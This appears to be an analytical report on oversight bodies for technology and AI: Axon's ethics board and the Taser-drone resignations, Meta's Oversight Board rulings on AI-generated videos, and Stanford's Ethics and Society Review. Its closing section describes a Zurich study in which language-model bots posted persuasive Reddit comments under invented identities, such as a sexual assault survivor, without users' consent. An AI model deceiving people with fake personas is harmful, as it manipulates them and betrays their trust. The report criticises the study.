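The members voted on the assumption that Axon would meet all the conditions. They also knew that Axon might run a pilot against their advice, and they wanted the same controls in place if it did.

Axon paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. Only three studies provided any evidence about cause and effect, and their findings conflicted. Chicago officers used force 10% more often after getting Tasers and did not use their guns less, although incidents fell once Axon had changed its training materials. A British study found that police used force 23% more often when officers with Tasers were on shift, but the more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. In Las Vegas,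 officers replaced some heavier force with Tasers, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The four in favour argued that police in the United States were fatally shooting more than a thousand people a year, and that a trial in a few cities was worth the risk with these safeguards. The eight accepted that the drone might save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt the safeguards, but doubted that police departments would follow them. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers almost never pay damages personally.

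A pilot would also take place in a well-run department, but Axon could sell a successful product to any of about 18,000 departments. Axon would not learn much about individual officers by vetting those departments. In Florida, just under 1,100 previously fired officers were working for police agencies in an average year. Members also disagreed about whether Axon would set a high standard for the market by going first or encourage competitors to sell armed drones with no safeguards.

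The board seems to have done everything that could be asked of an advisory board. Its members narrowed the question, commissioned evidence, stated what would make the project safer and explained why those measures still weren't enough. Axon had agreed to let them publish a full report.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly asked Axon to hold back.

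On 2 June Axon (2022) announced that it had formally begun developing a drone that would let a remote operator incapacitate a gunman in under 60 seconds. It promised a working prototype in 2023. Live feeds from cameras in schools would help the operator find the gunman, although the board had for years warned Axon against constant live surveillance. Near the end of its press release, Axon disclosed the vote against the police pilot and added that, after the shootings, it had asked the board to look at the idea again.

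The board replied within hours, and Axon posted the reply on Twitter. Members wrote that they disagreed about police drones but were unanimously concerned about how Axon had handled the school plan, according to Global News' *Taser-equipped drones in the works to stop school shootings*. Friedman called the idea "crackpot" because a drone can't get through a closed classroom door. Smith suggested in a Reddit Q&A that drones could travel through the vents.

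Smith defended the announcement by saying that Axon had not launched a product and that he wanted a public debate before people's attention moved on. He also pointed out that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone proposal. The former members regard the announcement as a breach of Axon's promise to consult them. They have the better case, since the promise covered technologies that Axon was still considering, and two days' notice of a completely different use gave the board little chance to discuss it. But part of the promise referred only to "launching a product", which gave Smith's defence some basis, and no outsider had the authority to decide who was right.

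On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith then announced that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", according to *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), a Reuters story published by Al Arabiya. The nine published their statement the next day.

The board had 11 members in 2019, and Axon appointed more people afterwards. Sources differ on how many it had in June 2022. The Policing Project's press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), gives 13, while Reuters, Fortune (2022) and the former members' later report give 12. Twelve is probably right, because it matches the number of votes cast and the former members had time to check it before publishing their report. The press release may have counted someone who did not vote.

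Only eight members had voted against the police pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. That member must have objected to the school plan, the way Axon announced it, or both.

### What resigning achieved

Once private advice had failed, the board's members could only criticise Axon in public or resign. Their non-disclosure agreements covered the project until Axon announced it, so in the two days when a public warning might have prevented the announcement, they could only plead with Axon in private. Even in their 2023 report, they used only product information that Axon had already made public.

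Resignation attracts attention partly because the people who resign give up their influence. Danielle Citron, a law professor on the board, had hesitated for that reason, telling NBC News, "If we all resign, then who's there?" The board disbanded shortly afterwards, so its members could no longer threaten to resign or see what Axon planned to build next.

Many observers count the board as a failure, and Schuett and colleagues list it with Google's council among the failures of AI ethics boards. The members spent a year considering a limited pilot and voted against it. Less than three weeks later, Axon announced a much more ambitious plan. Smith's argument for keeping the board weak was that he wanted police-sceptical opinions on it. He wrote on Reddit that if the board had power over the company, he would have to balance those opinions with others, which would defeat its purpose. That is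 a fair reason not to let such a board run Axon, but it doesn't justify ignoring the board's timetable. Axon could have given the board the right to delay an announcement by a month.

The case for the board is that Axon stopped the project. By Friday 3 June the board had voted against it, pleaded privately with the company for two days and unanimously criticised it in public, but Smith was still promoting the drones. Axon's share price had risen on the news, so investors weren't obviously pushing it to retreat. Two days later, with most of the board about to leave, Axon paused the project. Public criticism had also grown over those days, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had urged people to question Smith on Reddit. EFF (2022) thanked both those people and the board, though one of EFF's directors was among the nine board members who resigned.

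Nobody can separate the two influences, but the resignations probably made Axon pause the project sooner. The members also had more authority than other critics because they had taken the idea seriously for a year. Still, this was only a pause, and by that autumn Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to win support for armed drones.

### Axon after the board

In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which replaced both the ethics board and the Community Advisory Coalition. Its US and UK members review a limited number of early-stage products each year, as Axon explains in *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The members include two Americans who have been in prison and a mother whose son died from gun violence, so Axon has partly met the demand that civil rights groups made in 2018. But the council seems to have less technical knowledge than the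 old board, since Axon doesn't describe any member as a computer scientist.

The council also looks less independent. Axon calls it an independent body, but an Axon executive vice-president led it in 2023, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Axon declined to let The Markup interview members or to confirm whether they were advising on armed drones, and its website had no reports from the council or operating principles for it. Axon later posted a report on the council's work in 2023. It had also removed the old board's reports from its website, but they are still available because the Policing Project published them too.

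Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, in July 2023. Sky-Hero already sold devices that distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes non-violence, had proposed that Axon abandon Taser drones. Axon replied that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in an estimated 57% of fatal shootings by officers, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had resigned from the board, said that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

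Axon has since returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compare faces with a list of 6,341 people and a separate list of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. Police1 reported that about 50 officers wore the cameras and that the software did not alert them to matches, which staff checked later at the station. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch.

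The trial doesn't strictly contradict Axon's 2019 decision, which depended on the state of the technology. However, the board had said it would reconsider once face recognition was far more accurate and worked equally well for everyone, and by 2025 there was no such board to judge whether it did. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and outside scrutiny, according to the Daily Herald. Biometric Update reported that an opinion piece in the Edmonton Journal cited the board's 2019 advice to argue against the trial, so critics were still using the board's published work three years after it disbanded.

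Axon's drone business now also includes detecting other people's drones. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security chose Axon's system to monitor airspace and identify drones, according to Axon (2026). The same month Axon announced the Body 5, a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a better battery. These improvements weaken one of the practical obstacles to face scanning that the board pointed out in 2019.

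## Meta's Oversight Board and decisions that bind a company

Meta's Oversight Board has more power than Axon's advisers, who couldn't delay an announcement by even a day. Meta pays for the Board and has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board hears appeals from users who think Meta wrongly removed a post or left one up. It began work in 2020 with academics, media veterans and civil society figures as members, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. It reviews what people post rather than how Meta develops AI, but its recent cases include AI-generated videos, and some of its supporters now propose it as a model for AI companies.

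### A trust, a company and the members

In October 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, set up a trust under Delaware law. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the founding agreement, makes the trust irrevocable, so Meta can't take back money it has paid in. The trust funds a company it owns, Oversight Board LLC, which signs a contract with each Board member, pays the members and employs the Board's staff. Meta therefore doesn't directly pay the members who may rule against it.

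Meta chooses the trustees. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) allow three to six individual trustees and one corporate trustee, which helps with administration. The individual trustees also manage the LLC, where they approve the budget and formally appoint the Board's members. They may not interfere in cases.

To fill a vacancy, a committee of Board members interviews candidates and the whole Board votes on them. The managers then have 30 days to appoint or reject the winners. Meta helped recruit the first members, and as late as April 2024 the Oversight Board's *Board Member Privacy Notice* (2024) gave Meta "an active role" in screening and selection. The bylaws of June 2025 assign this work to the committee and mention no role for Meta, so either the practice has changed or the bylaws omit Meta's part in it.

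Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and the managers automatically renew anyone who has fulfilled their contract. The managers can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision about content. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) explains that the company gave the power of removal to the trust because people in a public consultation had worried that Facebook would hold it. Schuett and colleagues recommend this protection for ethics boards.

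Meta therefore has no direct control over a sitting member. Its influence comes from choosing the people who confirm new members and from funding the trust. It promised upfront funding for at least six years, and it decides on further payments after reading the trust's annual reports.

### A fake video of Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings. Text on the video presented it as live footage from Haifa, in northern Israel. The user who posted it was in the Philippines. The video got more than 700,000 views.

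Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's software never sent it to a human reviewer. Another program put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who had more material than they could review and didn't get to it. One of the six users exhausted Meta's internal appeals and then appealed to the Board. The Board's decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, gives this history.

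A committee of Board members chooses which appeals to hear. Staff then assign each standard case to a panel of five, at random where possible, with at least one member from the region the post mainly affects. Meta must give the panel the post, basic information about the person who posted or reported it, the history of the case and the reasons for its decision. The panel can ask for more, but Meta may refuse if it decides the material isn't reasonably needed, is legally privileged or isn't technically feasible to provide. In the Haifa case, Meta answered every question.

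The Board selected the case on 18 November 2025. In *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta said the video broke no rule on misinformation and could stay up. Its policy staff examined the video only after the Board had selected the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a warning label to be useful.

The Board also noticed signs that the page itself was deceptive and asked Meta who was behind it. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for violations that included using a false identity and artificially inflating engagement. Disabling the accounts also removed the page and the video.

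On 10 March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's original decision. It held that Meta should have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label, which is for realistic AI content especially likely to deceive the public about something important. By then the post was gone and the war had been over for more than eight months. The ruling came 112 days after the Board selected the case, longer than its target of 90 days.

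So the binding part of the decision changed nothing on Facebook. The Board had its practical effect earlier, when it asked Meta about the page. Meta might never have looked into the accounts otherwise.

### Why the Board uses human rights law

The Board checks a post against Meta's rules and against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The treaty binds governments rather than companies. But Meta's human rights policy commits it to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and the Board uses the treaty to work out what that commitment requires.

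A government that restricts speech has to pass three tests under Article 19:

- **Legality** asks whether a rule is public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and whether it limits the discretion of those who enforce it.
- **Legitimate aim** asks whether the restriction serves a purpose that the treaty recognises, such as protecting the rights of others.
- **Necessity and proportionality** ask whether a milder measure would work, and whether the restriction is in proportion to the interest it protects.

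Meta did badly on legality in the Haifa case. It has three labels for manipulated media, but the only detailed public description of them was in the Board's decisions. Meta also did not publish the penalties for users who fail to disclose that they used AI.

On legitimate aim, the Board repeated its view that preventing people from being misled does not by itself justify restricting speech. Preventing violence does, but the Board thought this video was unlikely to cause violence. Removing it was therefore disproportionate, while a label would tell viewers the truth and leave the video up. Some members wanted Meta to reduce the video's reach as well.

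Legal knowledge affected this reasoning. Reviewers who asked only whether the video was false would probably have deleted it. The legal tests also required the Board to consider whether users could have known the rule and whether a milder measure than deletion would be enough. Meta can't edit these tests, whereas Google could rewrite the AI principles its council was supposed to apply. Meta could still withdraw its commitment to the UN principles, but it would have to do so publicly.

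There are good objections to treating a company this way. Governments mostly affect speech by punishing or banning it, but Meta also ranks posts and so constantly decides who sees what. Tests designed for bans are less useful for ranking. The UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, whose reports the Board cites, accepts that companies don't have the obligations of governments, but argues that their impact requires them to ask the same kind of questions and that they have a wider range of tools than states for responding. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much a company may reduce a post's reach before it has in effect banned it.

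Another worry is that the tests leave so much to judgement that almost any result can look like law. A case from Scotland gives this some support. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video of a Labour councillor saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the company left it up without a label because the video accused only some refugees and seemed to be meant as comedy.

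The Board disagreed in September 2026 and ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a minority regarded the video as political speech aimed at the councillor's supposed opinions. If the video had not been hate speech, most members would have favoured the "High Risk AI" label, but some thought that too restrictive and others would have removed the video anyway.

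Judges split similarly, and the Board at least publishes its minority views. The law requires members to consider the same questions and explain their answers. It doesn't specify where the limit is, and a different panel might have set it elsewhere.

### Orders and recommendations

Meta must carry out a ruling on a post within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. This second duty could matter more, because weeks after the Haifa video appeared, the Board's researchers found several versions of it on Meta's platforms, none with a label.

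The Board controls what it publishes. Meta gets about three days to check a decision for personal information but can't otherwise change its substance. In return, members keep their deliberations confidential and speak about decisions only through joint statements.

Recommendations about policy don't bind Meta, but it has to answer them publicly within 60 days. This is close to the reform that Piper's report suggested for Google. The Board made seven recommendations in the Haifa case, and Meta replied on 8 May 2026. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, went through the replies in a blog post, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*:

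| What the Board recommended | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Stop relying only on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation | Already part of its work |
| Show users where content came from; watermark the output of Meta's AI tools; build better detection tools | Partly implemented |
| Use the "High Risk" labels far more often; publish the penalties for not disclosing AI use | Assessing feasibility |

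Mansour thought the existing work on misinformation was too slow for fast-moving conflicts, and complained that a few earlier recommendations had been "under assessment" for more than two years. An obligation to respond to recommendations is weaker than it looks if the company can meet it by saying it is still considering them.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations since 2021. It found that for 74% of them, Meta had implemented the recommendation, was working on it, or said it already did what was asked. Four of the seven Haifa recommendations would probably count as successes by that method, including the one where Mansour disputes that Meta is doing enough. Mansour says Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations in full or in part. This figure may rest on much the same broad count, since the percentages are so close, even though it sounds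 like a stronger claim.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, by its own count, according to Louise Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The total is slightly imprecise because Meta tracks some similar recommendations together, including requests from three different cases that it follows up as a single item. Both organisations also have an interest in a high success rate, since it makes the Board look effective and Meta look responsive.

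Still, some of the Board's advice has had far wider effects than any of its orders. The annual report lists the labelling of AI-created or altered content among the changes Meta made in response to the Board. The Board could order a label for the Haifa video only because Meta already had such labels.

### What the Board can't reach

Meta largely decides what the Board may hear. The bylaws exclude WhatsApp, private messages, Marketplace listings and several other kinds of content unless Meta reconsiders. After consulting the Board, Meta can change the rules on users' appeals if the LLC's managers agree, which they can't unreasonably refuse to do. But Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the Board's members to take back authority granted in the article on Meta's own commitments. The Board's jurisdiction has also grown slightly, with its first review of an entire account in the second half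 of 2025.

All of this concerns content that users create. The Board has no power over how Meta designs its feeds, whether it releases a new AI model, or what its chatbot tells users in private conversations. In the Haifa case, for example, the Board could order a label on one video, but it could only recommend that Meta watermark everything its own AI tools produce.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. The bylaws allow Meta to ask the Board for an opinion before making such a change, but Meta went ahead without doing so. The Board criticised the changes that April, when they were already in place, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. By September 2026 Meta was planning to test Community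 Notes in 16 South American countries, according to the German investment site FinanzNachrichten (2026). The Board saw benefits for free expression in the model but warned of its risks.

Meta's greatest power over the Board is its control of the budget. In 2024, Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three years. It then cut the Board's funding in early 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, according to techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). That May, Meta added $13 million, which heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* called a surprise. Paolo Carozza, another co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure the Board's work through 2028, and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations.

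This money also went into the trust, where Meta can't take it back. But Meta can let the trust run out of money, and techyes notes that the payment doesn't necessarily change plans to end funding after 2028. A Board that needs a new grant within two years has some reason to avoid upsetting Meta, even if no member consciously softens a decision.

The Oversight Board hasn't obviously been careful so far. In September 2026 it called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. It ordered Meta to remove the video of the Scottish councillor and a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations, according to Constantin (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

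The Board has also started to look beyond Meta. In July 2026 it published findings that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described this as an attempt to extend the Board's influence. In October the Board addressed AI companies directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). It has no binding authority over any of those companies, so outside Meta it can only advise. It may also be looking for new work because its funding after 2028 is uncertain.

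### Narrow power or broad advice

The Board's defenders think a body that decides particular cases and publishes its reasons is more useful than one that gives general advice. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* urges the leading AI companies to consider independent bodies of this kind, which would rule on whether a company's conduct matches its stated values. The article refers to Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Board, as a colleague, so its recommendation isn't neutral. But its comparison with the trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic is fair. The trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it, whereas anyone can read the Oversight Board's bylaws and find out who can remove a member.

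Deciding cases also lets the Board set its own agenda. Users bring cases to it, so Meta can't keep an embarrassing subject away by not mentioning it, whereas Axon's board could discuss only what Axon brought to it. Once the Oversight Board takes a case, Meta has to produce a file, defend its decision and respond in public to whatever the Board recommends. For a single post, this process satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability, including the possibility of consequences.

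But restoring or removing one post has almost no effect on Meta, which may be why it was willing to be bound. The Oversight Board could never order Meta to drop a whole product, while Axon's board, which could only advise, gave advice on face matching that concerned one. The Oversight Board's widest effects have also come through advice, and its binding power is probably most valuable for getting that advice heard.

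Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* calls for a layer of independent accountability between company self-regulation and the state. Meta's arrangement goes some way towards that, but it is still partly self-regulation because Meta appoints the trustees and controls future funding.

An AI company could best use a board like Meta's for decisions that it makes constantly and can reverse, such as banning a user or having a chatbot refuse to discuss a political subject. Each ruling would correct one mistake and might improve the rule behind it. For the release of a dangerous model, which may happen only once, a ruling afterward could come too late. The harm could follow within days, while the Haifa ruling came almost nine months after the post. Reviewers would need to see the evidence before the release and have the power to hold it back.

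## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review and ethics approval as a condition of funding

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, institutional review boards (IRBs) at American universities can stop work before it does harm. An IRB must approve research on human subjects before it starts, and can reject a study or demand changes. But much AI research doesn't count as human-subjects research, because the researchers train a model on existing data and never deal with participants. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to examine that kind of work, and makes taking part a condition of grant funding.

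### Why American boards look only at participants

Research ethics developed in response to medical experiments on people who had not consented and were often under extreme coercion. The codes that followed put individual subjects' welfare ahead of any benefit to science (Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024, *International scope of biomedical research ethics review*).

Under the US regulation, called the Common Rule, an IRB also should not consider the "possible long-range effects" of using a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. If researchers test a program that predicts which students will drop out of college, the IRB can ask whether the students agreed to take part and whether their records are safe. It isn't supposed to ask whether colleges will later use the program to turn away poor applicants.

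The official reason for this limit is that speculative risks might otherwise block useful research. Rothstein and colleagues suggest another justification, that a board free to weigh effects on society might excuse harm to participants because society would gain. Both worries are sensible, but of the 22 countries in the comparison, only the United States prohibits ethics committees from considering the societal implications of biomedical research. Eight countries require it and 13 permit it. The comparison covers rules more than practice, and in most of these countries it is generally not known how often committees discuss such questions or whether the discussion changes anything.

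American boards might also do the job badly if the rule were removed. Universities choose IRB members for their knowledge of science and research ethics, and many members may know little about, say, unequal access to health care. A few boards already work around the rule. Microsoft Research's ethics programme, for example, defines "human subjects" broadly enough to include risks to society, according to the web page of Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

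### Who has to sit on an IRB

The rules on IRB membership are more useful to copy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members with varying backgrounds. They must include people who know the institution's own commitments, the applicable law, and standards of professional conduct, so that the board can judge whether a study is acceptable under them. *IRB members should be knowledgeable, diverse* explains that the board also needs a member whose main concern is scientific, another whose main concern is not, and someone with no affiliation to the institution. According to the article, the rules seem to imply that a board needs a lawyer.

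Each kind of knowledge in the rule corresponds to a judgement the board has to make. If Google's council had had a similar rule, critics could have pointed to a judgement that none of its members was qualified to make. An AI company could write such a rule into its ethics board's charter, adding computer security or employment law if its products require them.

The rule doesn't specify how much law a member must know, and the regulations don't define "scientific" or "nonscientific", so an institution can comply by appointing a poorly qualified member. The rule does less to ensure independence than competence, since a five-member board needs only one member from outside the institution, and most American boards belong to the institutions whose research they review.

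### How the Stanford review works

In an email about a failed grant application, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that institutional review boards (IRBs) look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, developed this idea into the Ethics and Society Review with Satz, the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus. They recount this in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' question-and-answer article *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. They tied the review to funding because they reasoned that even researchers who never deal with an IRB need money. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which makes research grants, agreed not to release funds until a team had completed the review.

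The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers attach a statement of about one page to their grant proposal. For each risk to society, they describe the risk, give a principle that people in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit themselves to something specific in the design of this project.
2. HAI judges the academic merit of the proposals and passes on only those it wants to fund.
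3. Members of an interdisciplinary panel, mostly Stanford faculty, read each proposal with its statement. In the first year, two members read each one.
4. The panel clears the project with written comments or asks for more. It may raise new risks, suggest people the team should talk to, or propose other safeguards. This takes one to two weeks, and the researchers' written replies, including any new commitments, become an addition to their statement.
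5. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

Researchers leave risks to their own participants out of the ESR statement because an IRB will deal with those. According to the instructions in the Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, they should instead consider what happens when a company sells the technology or a government bases a policy on it.

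If the panel and a team can't agree, HAI's executive leadership decides. The panel can delay a grant and recommend against it, but cannot refuse it alone. This is deliberate, since the founders describe the panel as a coach. Levi said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that individual researchers ultimately make the decisions and should have a good reason for them and a plan to reduce the harms that can be reduced.

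Reviewing only the likely winners saves the panel a lot of reading. It also means HAI already wants to fund every project the panel sees, which must make it harder to recommend against one. But the research hasn't started, so its design is still easy to change.

The panel is internal, and its members judge colleagues whom they may meet again on a hiring committee. Outsiders also have little to inspect. Only people with university accounts can read Stanford's collection of example statements, because the researchers who shared them did not want them to be public.

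### A program that predicts poisons

In comments to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder, Stanford HAI (2024) described a team that proposed an algorithm to predict how toxic a new chemical would be. Such a tool could help chemists avoid making poisons, but it could also help someone find one.

The researchers noticed this themselves, with the help of examples in the instructions for the statement. They promised to tell users what the tool was for and to monitor how people used it. The panel did not think this was enough for a tool that would attract malicious users, and encouraged the researchers to develop stronger measures.

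The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. It voluntarily returned to the panel for more help, which led the panel to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

In this case the panel contributed mainly by judging whether the safeguards were good enough. A notice about intended uses won't deter a poisoner, and monitoring is of little use once people can run a copy of the program on their own computers. Researchers may be too fond of a safeguard they have just thought of to notice such weaknesses. But Stanford HAI doesn't report which safeguards the finished tool had, so the case doesn't show whether the review made the tool safer, only that it made the team work harder on a risk.

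### What the first-year study found

*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, evaluated the programme's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It cleared 25 with written comments and asked the other 16 teams for at least one further exchange. HAI eventually funded all 41.

The panel most often raised four issues: harm to minority groups, whether the research plan included the people it would affect, "dual use" (the technology being used for harm), and whether the data represented the population. In 80% of the projects that went through a further exchange, the panel found risks that the researchers had not mentioned. Magnus recalled that a team designing wearable robotic devices had thought carefully about participants' safety but had not considered the privacy problems that arise when people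 wear such devices outside a laboratory.

All the researchers who answered the survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. Among those who had a further exchange, the figure was 67%. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and called the results a pleasant surprise. But the survey had only 26 respondents, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half.

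A project led by the engineer Sarah Billington shows what "influenced" can mean. Her team wanted to design buildings that sense how their occupants are doing and adapt to them. Privacy was already a major part of the plan, but the panel asked whether a future employer in the building could use the sensors to monitor staff, a possibility the team hadn't thoroughly considered. The team clarified its safeguards and began considering new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data. It also expanded its research into how people do and do not want others to use information about them. Billington began to argue for privacy-preserving research in talks, as the panel had suggested.

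Those changes are real, but most are to plans and research questions. The study didn't measure whether the review reduced the harm any project later did. It had no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review, and the people who designed the programme also evaluated it. The respondents had just been through a process that led to a grant, and many probably hoped for another. The 100% approval rate could mean that the panel improved every doubtful project until it was acceptable, or that it was unwilling to recommend against any.

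Measuring later harm would be very difficult, because research can take years to reach a product and the company that builds the product may have no connection to Stanford. Checking whether researchers kept their ethics commitments would be much easier. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals, requires a final report within thirty days of the end of a project. The report should cover findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call doesn't ask for an account of the ethics commitments, but one more line could add that requirement.

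Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics committees in general should review research afterwards as well as beforehand. They think some researchers have come to treat approval as a formality to complete before the real work. At Stanford, the exchange between researchers and the panel is less mechanical than filling in a form, but the panel loses its leverage over a team once HAI releases the money.

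### Growth at Stanford and similar schemes elsewhere

By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, who were seeking more than $67 million in total. Staff record the risks that researchers and panel members raise, and Stanford HAI published the results:

| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias in data or algorithms | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
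| Making existing inequalities worse | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Harm from errors or malfunctions | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of the work | 26% |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23% |

These figures count concerns rather than harms, so even a serious danger would not appear in them if nobody at Stanford thought of it. Bias may rank first partly because the instructions mention it.

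The Stanford Daily reported in 2023 that the programme had also taken requests from researchers outside the grant process, and that students in a design course on AI went through a mock review. The newspaper said the programme's review was not meant to determine whether a proposal should get funding. HAI's 2026 call, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, still requires the statement. It also lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing proposals, so a bad review might now keep a team from getting a grant.

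Requiring ethics review as a condition of funding works only on researchers who need the money, and only if the funder wants the review. A $75,000 grant matters to a professor starting a project, but a team with a corporate sponsor can do the same research without the panel's review. An AI company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to satisfy.

The founders hoped that other universities and companies would adopt their review process, but clear examples are hard to find. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000, and faculty have limited time.

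European experience suggests that money and staff limit the scale of ethics review more than any principle does. Under Horizon 2020, a large European Union research programme, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants filled in a checklist, and programme staff could exempt some straightforward cases from outside screening. At least two independent experts screened the rest, and serious or complex issues received a fuller assessment. These experts were further removed from the applicants than Stanford's panel, whose members work at the same university as the applicants.

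According to its *Framework for research ethics*, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, considers suspending payments or ending a grant already under way if an ethics committee finds that the project needs changes so large that the council can no longer support it.

The United States could do something similar through the NSF. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act requires the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals, and Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024) reports that the agency asked for advice on how to do so. The Stanford group pointed out that applicants already describe how their work might benefit society and could describe possible harms in the same place. It recommended adding one or two suitable reviewers to existing panels, which might take less time than creating a separate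 process like Stanford's.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A Swiss case shows what can happen when an ethics committee reviews a study in advance but has no power over the researchers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether a language model could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. Their bots posted more than a thousand AI-written comments, some under invented identities that included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

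The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, and the experiment broke the platform's guidelines. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide a service. Researchers therefore have to inform them about the risks, even low ones.

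An ethics committee in the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the study and made recommendations, but the researchers did not follow them, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review process’* (2025). The committee's assessments are not legally binding, and researchers are themselves responsible for carrying out a project, according to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

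A less intrusive method was available. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's moderators compared the study with OpenAI's work. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the same forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. The Zurich team would have lost some realism this way, because a downloaded archive can't show whether a live conversation changes somebody's mind. The team could also have recruited volunteers, though people who know they are in an experiment may argue differently.

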